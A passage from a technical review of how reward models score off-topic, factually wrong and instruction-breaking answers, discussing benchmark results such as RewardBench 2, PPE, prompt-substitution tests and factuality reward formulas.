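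In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report results on each of the five benchmarks for eight reward models, including two of their own. The figures appear to be pairwise accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mean of the eight models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition maths | 69% | 62.7–72.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 64% | 53.9–67.7% |
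| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 59% | 53.8–64.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56% | 52.7–57.5% |
| MBPP-Plus | Short Python programs | 55% | 43.9–65.3% |

Instruction violations rank in the middle. All eight models do worse on IFEval than on MATH and MMLU-Pro, although for one the gap to MMLU-Pro is only 0.1 points. Seven of the eight do better on IFEval than on GPQA. For these models, then, a wrong answer to a hard science question is more likely to outscore a correct answer than one that breaks an instruction. MMLU-Pro and GPQA both test knowledge, but the gap between them (about 9 points) is larger than the gap between MMLU-Pro and IFEval (5 points), so the difficulty of the question seems to matter at least as much as the type of error.

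Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older reward model, has been tested on both RewardBench 2 and PPE. On RewardBench 2, it scores 73.7% on Factuality and 40.3% on Precise Instruction Following, a gap of about 33 points. On PPE, it scores 53.9% on MMLU-Pro and 53.8% on IFEval, which is almost no gap. The two benchmarks use different measures, so the sizes of the gaps aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that instruction violations aren't always the hardest type of error.

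But PPE is an imperfect check. Picking the wrong option in a science quiz is not quite the same mistake as putting a false claim into an otherwise good explanation. IFEval's instructions differ from those in RewardBench 2, and PPE has no off-topic part. Most of the eight reward models are also old. The best of them gets 63.8% on PPE's correctness part, while Wang and colleagues list an average of 75.1% for the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The results are a useful record of older models, but newer ones may well have a different order.

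The order can depend on how the results are counted, even on the same responses. When Wang and colleagues also had their reward model pick the top-scoring response from a larger group of candidates, its pick was correct on 62.9% of IFEval prompts and 50.8% of MATH prompts. On the pairwise-style figures, however, MATH was easier than IFEval for both versions of their model. One reason may be that the share of correct picks depends on how many candidates are correct. If 30 of the 32 responses to a maths prompt are wrong, the pick will be wrong if any one of those 30 scores above both correct ones.

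### Comparing one error with another

RewardBench 2 and PPE compare each wrong answer with a correct one, never with a different type of wrong answer, so they can't show whether a reward model scores a false answer above or below an off-topic one. For the egg question from the start, one reward model might give 3 to the correct answer, 1 to the answer with the wrong boiling time and −1 to the poaching recipe. Another might give them 3, −1 and 1. Both would get full marks because they score the correct answer above each wrong one, although they rank the two wrong answers in opposite order.

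Comparing the scores of wrong answers across the parts of RewardBench 2 wouldn't help, because the prompts differ and scores from different prompts have no common zero. Measuring how far wrong answers score below correct ones avoids that problem, but those margins would still depend on the prompt and the seriousness of the error as well as its type. A direct test would need several wrong answers to the same prompt, each with a different type of error, as in the egg table. It would also need a standard for which of them should score lowest, and that depends on how the answer will be used.

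Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, come somewhat closer to such a comparison, although they studied a judge rather than a reward model. They had GPT-4o rank ten responses to each question, all from different language models, and then selected responses that were far apart in the ranking. They also split a reference answer into points and weighted each point from 1 to 3 by importance. They measured separately how well a response covered the points and how many it contradicted.

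Coverage matched GPT-4o's ranking better than contradictions did on seven of the ten datasets. On PaperAssist, for example, the rank correlation was 0.43 for coverage and 0.22 for contradictions. On the conversation-memory dataset, the correlation was slightly higher for contradictions (0.88) than for coverage (0.84). Yu and colleagues suggest that missing information affects the ranking of long answers more than isolated contradictions do.

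This is weak evidence about which error GPT-4o treats as worse. A response that contradicts a point usually fails to cover it too, so the coverage measure also reflects factual errors. Contradictions may also be rare in these responses, in which case they can have little effect on the overall ranking even if each one lowers a response several places. Leaving out part of an answer is a milder fault than answering a different question, so the result can't be applied to off-topic answers.

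## Are off-topic answers ranked below on-topic ones?

Good reward models nearly always score an answer to an unrelated prompt below an answer to the actual prompt. They are much less reliable when the off-topic answer overlaps with what the user wanted, either by answering a similar question or by starting on topic and then drifting. Tests therefore give very different results depending on which kinds of off-topic answer they include.

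### Polished answers to a neighbouring question

The first RewardBench, from 2024, covered off-topic answers in its Chat Hard part. In 226 of that part's 456 pairs (LLMBar's Neighbor and GPTInst sets), the rejected response answers a different question, often in better prose than the chosen one. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models as baselines for a new method. They used Google's Gemma 2 language models and 70,000 pairs from a preference collection, both from 2024. The 2-billion-parameter model ranked 97.8% of pairs correctly in RewardBench's easier Chat part, but only 54.8% in Chat Hard. The 9-billion-parameter model ranked 96.4% and 63.4% correctly.

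Those Chat Hard scores combine 137 pairs based on ordinary preferences with 319 from LLMBar's adversarial sets. The smaller model ranked 250 of the 456 pairs correctly. If it did as well on the ordinary pairs as on Chat, it got about 134 of them right, which leaves 116 of the 319 adversarial pairs, or 36%. If it got only 80% of the ordinary pairs right, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs would still be only 44%. So it probably scored the wrong answer higher on most of the adversarial pairs. Under the same assumptions, the larger model's accuracy on these pairs would be between 49% and 56%.

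Zeng and colleagues filtered the adversarial pairs to be hard, so this result is less bad than it sounds. The best classifier's 98.4% on Focus doesn't measure progress since their study, because Focus had no such filter and its wrong answers aren't deliberately better written than the correct one.

### The same answer under a different prompt

The answers in a Chat Hard pair differ in both topic and polish. If the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, it may have failed to detect that the answer is off-topic, or detected it but given more weight to the writing. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated topic from polish by keeping the response fixed and changing the prompt. Length, tone and author stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the prompt.

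They took the responses to 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, and scored each one under its own prompt $x$. They then scored it under four other prompts drawn at random from the dataset, and under three related prompts that a language model had written to ask for something else. The penalty for a wrong prompt $x'$ is the average drop in score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores under the original prompts:

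$$\text{penalty}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[s(x,y)-s(x',y)\big]}{\operatorname{SD}\big[s(x,y)\big]}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of a model's scores is necessary because reward models use different scales. If the standard deviation is 2 and responses lose 6 points on average under a wrong prompt, the penalty is 3. Match accuracy is the share of responses that score higher under their own prompt than under any of the four random ones, which would be 20% by chance.

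| Reward model | Penalty, random prompts | Match accuracy, random prompts | Penalty, related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2.77 | 99% | 1.75 |
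| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 |

The Tulu model is the exception. It scored about one response in eight at least as high with one or more of four random prompts as with the right prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did this for about one response in a hundred. The Skywork model's penalty for a wrong prompt is about a third smaller when that prompt is related to the right one than when it is random, which makes sense if an answer to a related prompt is partly useful. The Tulu model's penalty is nearly the same in both cases.

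Part of the gap between these two models comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The Tulu model's scores vary more from prompt to prompt, which raises its standard deviation and lowers its penalty. Differences between prompts account for 64% of the variance in its scores, compared with 53% for the Skywork model. Dividing only by the spread within prompts still leaves most of the gap, with penalties of about 1.8 for the Tulu model and 4.6 for the Skywork model.

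Rewording a prompt without changing the task had little effect on scores. For all seven models, variation in a response's score across three paraphrases made up at most 5% of the total variance. The penalty for off-topic answers therefore depends mostly on what the prompt asks for, not on its exact wording.

The pattern also held on the older HelpSteer dataset, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested thirteen models, including three language models used as judges. Eleven of the thirteen had a match accuracy of at least 94%. The Tulu model again scored 88%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used as a judge, scored 86%.

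A higher human rating did little to raise a response's score under the wrong prompt. On HelpSteer, a response rated one standard deviation higher scored 0.39 to 0.59 standard deviations higher under its own prompt, depending on which of six reward models scored it. These figures control for the rating of another response to the same prompt. Under random wrong prompts, the effect ranged from −0.20 to 0.23 and was negative for three of the six models. On HelpSteer2, the effect under wrong prompts was positive but mostly small. The Tulu model was again the exception, with an effect of 0.40 under the right prompt and 0.31 under a wrong one. A reward model like this is the most likely to prefer a polished off-topic answer to a clumsy correct one.

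These results depend on including the end-of-response marker, which is easy to overlook. A classifier reward model takes its score from the last token, which is normally this marker. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, the penalty for random prompts fell by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use a marker, and by 0.57 in the fifth, the Tulu model. Someone who forgot the marker could easily conclude that a good reward model barely uses the prompt.

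### How a constant can distort the comparison

In practice, a reward model compares several answers to one prompt. The prompt-substitution test instead scores one answer under different prompts, so its result depends on the per-prompt constant $c(x)$ that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. Adding this constant to every score changes the drop in score from the right prompt $x$ to a wrong prompt $x'$ by $c(x)-c(x')$, which can be any number.

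Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores to two answers about eggs.

| | Hard-boiling answer | Poaching answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under the hard-boiling prompt | 3 | −1 |
| Under the poaching prompt | 0 | 4 |

The hard-boiling answer scores 3 points lower under the wrong prompt than under its own, and the poaching answer scores 5 points lower. Adding 5 to both scores under the poaching prompt gives the hard-boiling answer a 5 there, compared with 3 under its own prompt, so it seems to fit the wrong prompt better. But the poaching answer still scores 4 points higher than the hard-boiling answer under the poaching prompt.

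The distortion disappears when both swaps count equally. The poaching answer's loss has grown from 5 points to 10 while the hard-boiling answer's has gone from 3 to −2, and the average is 4 either way. This works for any two prompts $x$ and $x'$ with answers $y$ and $y'$:

$$\big[s(x,y)-s(x',y)\big]+\big[s(x',y')-s(x,y')\big]=\big[s(x,y)-s(x,y')\big]+\big[s(x',y')-s(x',y)\big].$$

The left side adds the losses from two changes of prompt. The right side adds two ordinary margins, each between two answers to the same prompt, so the constants cancel. If every prompt in a dataset serves as the wrong one equally often, the average loss therefore equals the average margin between a prompt's own answer and answers to other prompts. Drawing four wrong prompts at random for each response comes close to this balance. So the Skywork model's average loss of 3.16 also means that an unrelated answer scores,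 on average, about three standard deviations below the prompt's own answer.

Match accuracy lacks this protection because it counts each response separately. The penalty for related prompts also lacks it, because those prompts, which a language model wrote, have no answers of their own in the test. If a reward model lowered the scores for all related prompts by a constant amount, every response would appear to fit its original prompt better.

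Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked whether the models favor the original prompt regardless of the response. They replaced each response with a fixed reply that thanks the user for the question and promises to help. This reply fits no prompt in particular, so the original prompt should score highest only by chance. Against four random prompts, where chance is 20%, it scored highest 19 to 21% of the time. Against the three related prompts, where chance is 25%, it scored highest 43% of the time with the DPA model and 47% with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The other five models were at chance. Part of the DPA and Skywork models' penalty for related prompts therefore does not depend on the response.

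### Removing or replacing the question

An experiment with mathematics seems at first to contradict all this. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question and found that reward models still picked good solutions.

Xu and colleagues tested four reward models trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, not on preferences. Two build on Llama 3.1 and score a solution as a whole or step by step. The other two are step-by-step models from the Skywork-o1 series. Step-by-step models use the score of the last step as the score of the solution. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues repeated the selection without the question, and again with a question from a different problem. The table shows how often the solution picked from eight was correct,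 averaged over four sets of maths problems.

| Reward model | One solution, no selection | Right question | No question | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork-o1, 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, whole solution | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, step by step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Removing the question lowered results by between 0.2 and 3.0 percentage points. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and hardly need to understand the problem. But selection with the Skywork models had gained only about 2 points, so even a small drop could be a large share of the gain. The two Skywork models lost 11% and 39% of their gain from selection, and the two Llama models lost 29% and 23%. The question clearly mattered, though most of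 the gain remained without it.

A wrong question did much more damage than a missing one. It wiped out the gain for three of the four reward models, and the two Llama models' picks became slightly worse than a single unselected solution. A reward model that ignored the question would have made the same picks regardless, so these models do use the question when there is one. They can often still pick well without it. One likely reason is that a worked solution tends to repeat the important parts of the problem, such as the numbers and what they refer to, so an algebra mistake is visible either way.

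These results don't test whether an off-topic answer would outscore an on-topic one. All eight solutions answer the same problem, so they are either all on topic or all off-topic, depending on the question they are paired with. The low scores in the last column show that the reward models no longer pick out the solution that is correct for the original problem, which is unsurprising.

Xu and colleagues also changed only the numbers in a question. With the smaller Skywork model, this changed the scores more than replacing the whole question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They measured only the size of the change, but the scores probably fell, since a solution that starts from 12 apples is wrong if the number in the question is changed to 35. In mathematics, then, even a very similar question can be easy to tell apart from the original because a single number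 shows the mismatch, whereas ordinary prose rarely contains such a clear sign.

### Answers that drift off topic

An answer can also begin on topic and then drift off it. Lu and colleagues tested this by rewriting good responses to make them longer. One rewrite keeps the meaning, while the instructions for another allow "mild topical drift". The reward model should score the rewrite that keeps the meaning higher.

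| Reward model | Ordinary training | With the added prompt signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 39.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 50.0% | 64.2% |

The models in the last column had an extra signal during training. Lu and colleagues first trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. A large error suggests that the response has little to do with the prompt, so they added the difference between the two responses' errors to the Bradley-Terry loss. This also raised the larger model's Chat Hard score from 63.4% to 68.9%. A proper refusal of a harmful request looks off-topic too, so they switched the signal off for the most extreme 7% or so of the training pairs. The larger model's RewardBench Safety score still fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.2%.

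The ordinary 9B model didn't distinguish drifting answers from faithful ones in this test, and the 2B model scored the drifting ones higher, but the rewrites make both results weak evidence about how the models treat drift. In the published example, the question is why the Kardashians are so famous. The drifting version covers the same television show and careers as the faithful one, then adds comments on social media and ends with a question about what this says about our values. Neither version answers the question very well. The drifting one is padded and a little irritating, but it answers about as well as the faithful one, so a reader could reasonably rate the two equally. It is also clearly longer, so a preference for length could raise its score.

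The sample size is also unclear. Lu and colleagues describe 300 response pairs, 100 each on general helpfulness, maths and safety, but report results only for helpfulness. Most of the percentages don't match a whole number of pairs out of 100 or 300. If the sample was about 100, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, and the improvement from 50.0% to 64.2% is only just larger than chance would explain. The test suggests that ordinary reward models don't reliably penalise mild drift, but it doesn't show how far an answer has to stray before they do.

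### Unrelated answers and near misses

Another part of the prompt-substitution test comes closest to measuring that distance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took between 170 and 199 single-question prompts from HelpSteer2 and tried three kinds of variant on six of the reward models. If a prompt asks how to boil an egg and peel it cleanly, a sub-question might ask only about peeling it, and a superset question might ask about boiling, peeling and storing it. The third kind of variant moves the request to a different domain.

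| Variant of the prompt | Penalty for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Penalty for Tulu-3-8B-RM | Match accuracy, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different domain | 2.67 | 1.22 | 97–99% |
| Superset question | 1.00 | 0.67 | 90–95% |
| Sub-question | 1.15 | 0.70 | 69–79% |

Each prompt probably had one variant of each kind. If so, random scoring would be right 50% of the time, and each of the six models scored between a fifth and a third of the responses at least as high under the sub-question as under the prompt they were written for.

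For both models in the table, sub-questions have a larger average penalty than superset questions but a much lower match accuracy, so their effect must vary more from one response to the next. This is plausible because a response that covers boiling and peeling does answer a question about peeling, and how much the extra material matters depends on how much there is. A superset question nearly always leaves the response incomplete, which is a small but consistent fault.

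Some of the apparent failures on sub-questions may therefore be correct judgements. Others may come from the constants, because these variants are also newly written prompts and the fixed-reply check covered only the random and related ones. Even so, the results don't show that reward models consistently score near misses below answers to the exact question.

It's fair to say that most current reward models consistently rank unrelated answers below on-topic ones, though the Tulu model does not. Even small models usually rank them correctly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained five reward models on Qwen3-0.6B with the Bradley-Terry loss and only 6,667 preference pairs, and all five reached a match accuracy of 87 to 92% against four random prompts. The standard reward model that scored below chance on Focus was also built on Qwen3-0.6B. Its training data was different, so this isn't a controlled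 comparison. But it fits the other results: a model can learn to reject answers on a different subject from a few thousand pairs and still fail when the wrong answer shares the prompt's subject.

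## Are factually wrong answers ranked below accurate ones?

A factual error is usually harder to spot than a change of subject, because a false answer can differ from an accurate one by a single word. The 21 systems on the 2025 RewardBench 2 list still ranked the accurate answer above three inaccurate ones on 67% to 87% of Factuality prompts. But more than half of the factual errors were made by language models told to make mistakes, and reward models seem to catch these more easily than accidental ones.

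### Knowing the fact or noticing a cue

Replacing "fastest" with "slowest" makes the stale-bread answer false, but it reads just as well. To score the false version lower because it is false, a reward model must have inherited some knowledge about bread from the language model it is built on.

Other false statements, like the "bat-smacking bonus" in the cricket answer, look wrong even to someone who doesn't know the subject. In the Math part of RewardBench 2, one rejected answer calls a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse, on the grounds that 80° is greater than 90°.

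A test score mixes knowledge with the ability to notice such cues. Suppose a reward model knows the relevant fact for a share $k$ of the pairs and ranks all of those correctly. On the rest it relies on cues, and ranks a share $c$ correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is then

$$p = k + (1-k)\,c.$$

If $k$ is 40% and the cues are useless, $c$ is 50% and the accuracy is 70%. If the cues give the right order in 80% of the remaining pairs, the accuracy is 88%, although $k$ is still 40%. Cues can also favor the wrong answer. For example, the claim that bread goes stale by drying out is false but familiar. If most of the errors were like that, $c$ might be 30% and the accuracy 58%.

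### Natural errors are harder than induced ones

Malik and colleagues compared three sources of wrong answers for Factuality: models answering normally, models told to make subtle errors, and both together. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers came from models answering normally, which Malik and colleagues took as a sign that reward models are good at detecting errors made on instruction. They don't report the scores for this comparison, so the size of the gap is unknown. They used both sources in the final set because models answering normally would have given them fewer items on their own.

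The published scores limit the possible gap between accuracy on natural and induced errors. If the reported counts of these errors refer to items, about 56% of the set is induced. The Skywork model with the highest average scored 84.6% overall. Even if it caught every induced error, it must have got at least about 65% of the natural items right, since 0.56 × 100% + 0.44 × 65% is roughly 84.6%. If natural errors were at least as hard for this model as induced ones, its accuracy on them was between about 65% and 85%.

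The difference may come from which facts the models have learned, rather than from cues. A language model usually has to have learned the correct fact to write a subtle error about it on request. Induced errors therefore tend to concern facts that language models have learned, and a reward model built on a similar language model has probably learned them too. Natural errors are more common where language models have not learned the fact or have learned it incorrectly. In the formula, natural errors could lower $k$, $c$ or both. Separating these possibilities would require comparing natural and induced false versions of the same facts.

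On either explanation, a test built from induced errors probably overstates how often a reward model catches the errors a policy makes without being told to. This applies to RM-Bench's chat items too, because the builders inserted the errors. The low scores of mostly older reward models on PPE's knowledge questions, where every error is natural, support the same conclusion. Tests with induced errors can still show which of two reward models is better, because scores on the different versions of Factuality were highly correlated, but they are less useful for estimating how many errors a reward model will miss.

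A reward model can also agree with a label for reasons unrelated to the truth of the answer. Land and Bikel examined preference-benchmark labels that their method had identified as wrong. In one example, the answer marked as better says that Japanese women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.6% on Factuality, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that benchmark items may have leaked into its 40 million training pairs, or that its developers optimised it for such benchmarks, but they can't tell which from the responses alone. In either case, the 84.6% would partly reflect fitting to the benchmark.

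### One false statement in a long answer

Most test answers are no longer than a few hundred tokens. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can also detect a single false statement in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They had a Gemini 2.5 model answer each of 100 prompts at eight lengths. GPT-4o then wrote a false statement to fit a particular place in each answer. The rejected response contains this statement, and the chosen response has a similar but true one in the same place. The two responses are otherwise identical, so length, style and the awkwardness of an inserted sentence can't explain much of a difference in score.

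The number of positions grows with length, from one in the shortest answers to eight in the longest. This gives 36 combinations of length and position, or 3,600 pairs across 100 prompts. Another 3,600 pairs test harmful content in the same way. Huang and colleagues ran the test on one classifier and one generative judge, both from 2024.

| Model | Effect of the answer's length | Effect of the error's position |
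|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (classifier) | Small | More accurate when the error is near the end |
| GPT-4o (judge) | Fairly accurate at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, generally less so beyond that | Less accurate when the error is in the middle than at the beginning or end |

GPT-4o's weakness in the middle of a text is common in language models given long inputs. The classifier's pattern is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the responses in its training pairs differ mostly towards the end, so it learned to give the end more weight. An error's distance from the last token, where the classifier produces its score, doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because accuracy didn't clearly fall in longer answers, where errors are further from the end on average. With about 100 pairs for each combination of length and position, individual results have a margin of error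 of up to 10 percentage points, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

GPT-4o also wrote the false statements it later judged, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. All the errors are induced, so the test is better evidence about where these two models miss errors than about how many they would miss in practice.

### How the score changes as an answer unfolds

A reward model's final score doesn't show which words lowered it. The scoring layer can produce a number after every token, but ordinary training uses only the last one and leaves the others close to noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* changes the training so that the earlier numbers become meaningful. It adds one term to the loss that pulls the score at each token towards the final score, and another that pulls it towards the score at the next token. For a response of $K$ tokens, the score $s_k$ after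 token $k$ should then approximate the final score one would expect from the text so far:

$$s_k \approx \mathbb{E}\big[s_K \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k\big].$$

For a reward model built on Qwen3-32B, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% when the model scored only the first half of each response. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed (93.5% and 93.6%).

The specially trained model then scored five answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?"

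| Answer | Movement of the score |
|---|---|
| Rome | Ends highest of the five |
| It is Rome | Falls at first, then rises sharply at "Rome" |
| Rome, also known as The Eternal City | Falls after "Rome", then partly recovers |
| Rome, also known as The City of Love | Falls after "Rome" |
| Rome, GA | Falls after "Rome" |

The most useful comparison is between the two nicknames. "The City of Love" looks wrong only to someone who knows that it usually refers to Paris, so the model seems to have used that knowledge. But the true nickname also lowered the answer's score. After the words "also known as", the answer could continue truthfully or falsely, which would explain why the expected final score falls before anything false appears. A drop in the middle of an answer is therefore not enough to locate an error.

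In another example, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the answer has 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as the correct numbers follow. If scores from ordinary reward models recover in a similar way, that could be one reason the classifier in the long-answer test missed more of the early errors.

These few examples come from one specially trained model, and they don't show how an ordinary reward model arrives at its score. The new training also didn't clearly improve detection of factual errors. The Qwen3-32B version scored 73.7% on Factuality, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

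### Errors of calculation and reasoning

Recognising a mistake in a worked solution depends more on skill than on stored facts. In one example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the solution goes from $2y=2$ to $y=2$, and the reward model's score falls sharply at that step. A model that can do the algebra can find this error from the text alone.

The choice of base model can matter more for maths than for other facts. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined preference data, the one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a language model that is strong at maths, scored 71.6% on Math. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7%, and even the 70-billion-parameter version scored only 69.9%. The two small models were nearly equal on Factuality, at 74.7% and 74.3%. However, a base model that is strong at maths doesn't always produce a better reward model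 for maths. When trained on only the Tulu portion of the data, the Qwen and Llama models scored 64.5% and 63.9% on Math. The Math section has 183 items, so each score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Training data made a large difference on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with the special training for intermediate scores, got 23.7 out of 100 after training on general preferences and 44.9 after training on maths solutions.

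Writing out the reasoning before giving a verdict may also help. On the maths pairs in Long-form RewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2% as a generative judge, while the listed classifiers scored between 65% and 79%. Huang and colleagues attribute generative judges' advantage to written reasoning. But the other five generative judges scored between 70% and 80%, about the same as the better classifiers, so most of the advantage may be specific to Gemini.

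### When the facts are in a supplied document

Many systems search for documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A reward model can then compare an answer with the documents instead of relying on what it learned in training. ContextualJudgeBench, a test set of 2,000 pairs of answers, measures how well reward models do this. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) compared general reward models with ones they had trained on 4,000 pairs that came with documents. When the question in a training pair is answerable, the chosen answer is relevant and supported by the documents, and the rejected one is irrelevant or unsupported.

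In the table below, the faithfulness columns show how often a reward model preferred the answer that stayed within the documents. The last column covers questions that the documents don't answer, where the correct response is to say so. Choosing at random would score 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries | Correct refusal preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
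| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 72.8% | 62.8% | 8.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 76.8% | 61.2% | 23.2% |
| RAGferee, Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| RAGferee, Mistral Small 24B | 87.2% | 75.6% | 81.6% |

The general reward models detect many unsupported claims, but far from all. On refusals, they do much worse than chance. In 92% of pairs, the smaller Skywork model scored an answer that the documents don't support above a correct statement that the documents don't contain the answer. An unsupported answer may be true, but a reward model with this preference would train a policy to make something up when its sources don't contain the answer. A likely cause is that general preference data contain few cases where refusing is the better response.

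The documents account for most of the specialised models' advantage. When Coman and colleagues trained the same models without the documents, overall accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench fell from 70–76% to 52–57%, about the level of the general reward models.

On another test set, RAG-RewardBench, the order is reversed. General reward models scored 67% to 74% and the specialised ones 59% to 63%. Removing the documents lowered the general models' scores by 3 to 5 points, so they did not need the documents for most of their correct choices. Coman and colleagues conclude that this test mainly measures general answer quality. That is plausible, but the specialised models improved without the documents. They may have learned a narrow idea of what counts as support that fails on material unlike their training data.

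Reward models that do well on general facts don't necessarily do well on documents either. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.7% on the document-based part of Long-form RewardBench, where chance is 25%, while the older Skywork model in the table scored 73.2%. Language models labelled these answers by overall quality, so the gap can't be attributed to factual errors alone.

Documents can themselves be wrong or misleading. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the novel *1984* was published in 1949. An answer that Orwell wrote it in 1949 seems to agree with the document, but the document doesn't say when he wrote it, and he wrote it in 1948. Ma and colleagues trained a reward model to check each sentence of an answer against the documents and then reason about whether the sentence is true.

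The new method was tested on answers to real search queries, in which human annotators had labelled every sentence. The F1 score for incorrect sentences combines the share of flagged sentences that are really incorrect with the share of incorrect sentences that the model flags. A perfect score is 1. A model trained on whole-answer scores reached 0.26, one trained on sentence labels 0.32, and the best version of the new method 0.34. If about 13% of the sentences are incorrect, which is roughly the share of incorrect answers in the data, flagging every sentence would score 0.23. These models were poor at finding false sentences, even with documents to consult.

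### Checking the claims one at a time

Some developers use a pipeline that looks up the facts instead of relying on a reward model to spot errors unaided. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses one such pipeline, VeriScore, as a baseline. A language model splits the answer into verifiable claims. For each claim, a keyword search finds the four most relevant 256-token passages, and the language model checks whether they support it.

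The counts then have to become a reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses the following formula for well-formed answers, where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number with support:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}].$$

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards general quality and relevance as judged by a language model. A false claim lowers the accuracy term. But adding a true claim always raises it, because $(F+1)/(T+2)$ is greater than $F/(T+1)$ whenever $F$ is less than $T+1$. A true claim also raises the detail term, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

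A wrong answer can therefore outscore an accurate one even if the pipeline checks every claim correctly. An answer with five true claims gets 5/6 (0.83) for accuracy, while an answer with 19 true claims and one false one gets 19/21 (0.90). The longer answer also gets more for detail, so only the third part of the formula could reverse the order.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this weakness in practice with FactGRPO, a reward that combines supported claims with a relevance term. The relevance term contributed little, and in biographies the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every method that produces long responses, about two fifths of those responses contained such claims. Two other factuality rewards, KnowRL and FAITH, rated the answers of a model trained with a method called FLAME above those of the original model, but none of the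 factuality benchmarks in the comparison did.

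## Are answers that break an instruction ranked below answers that follow it?

Reward models score answers that follow an instruction above answers that break it more often than chance, but only slightly more often on the hardest tests. This seems surprising, because a few lines of code can reliably check many of these instructions. One reason may be that breaking an instruction is often a small flaw in an otherwise good answer. It also isn't always obvious that such an answer should rank lower.

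### When following a rule spoils the answer

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. The paper introduced IFBench, the source of RewardBench 2's constraints. A normal recipe breaks the rule by repeating words such as "the" or "add". A recipe that follows it would be terse and might be hard to cook from.

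Which recipe is better depends on the criterion, as with the egg answers, and Malik and colleagues left the question open. Scoring the normal recipe higher is clearly a mistake only if the two are otherwise equally good, so RewardBench 2 takes all four answers to a prompt from one language model. FollowBenchEval, a set of answer pairs from *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), also takes both answers in a pair from one model. Its prompts set rules such as a 20-word limit on a summary.

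Matched answers show whether a reward model notices a broken rule, but not how heavily it penalises one. Suppose a score is the quality of the answer minus a penalty $d$ for breaking the rule. If the answer that breaks the rule is better by $g$ in other respects, the margin is

$$s(\text{follows}) - s(\text{breaks}) = d - g.$$

With matched answers, $g$ is zero, so any positive penalty, whether 0.1 or 5, gives the right order. But a reward model with a penalty of 0.1 will rank the rule-breaking answer first if that answer is otherwise better by 0.2. A reward model with a perfect score on matched answers may therefore still get the order wrong in ordinary use, where quality varies.

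Another option is to judge each answer on its own instead of comparing two. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 820 answers, each labelled as following its instruction or not. Its developers first tried LLMBar's pairs but found them unreliable for this purpose because "preference does not indicate instruction following".

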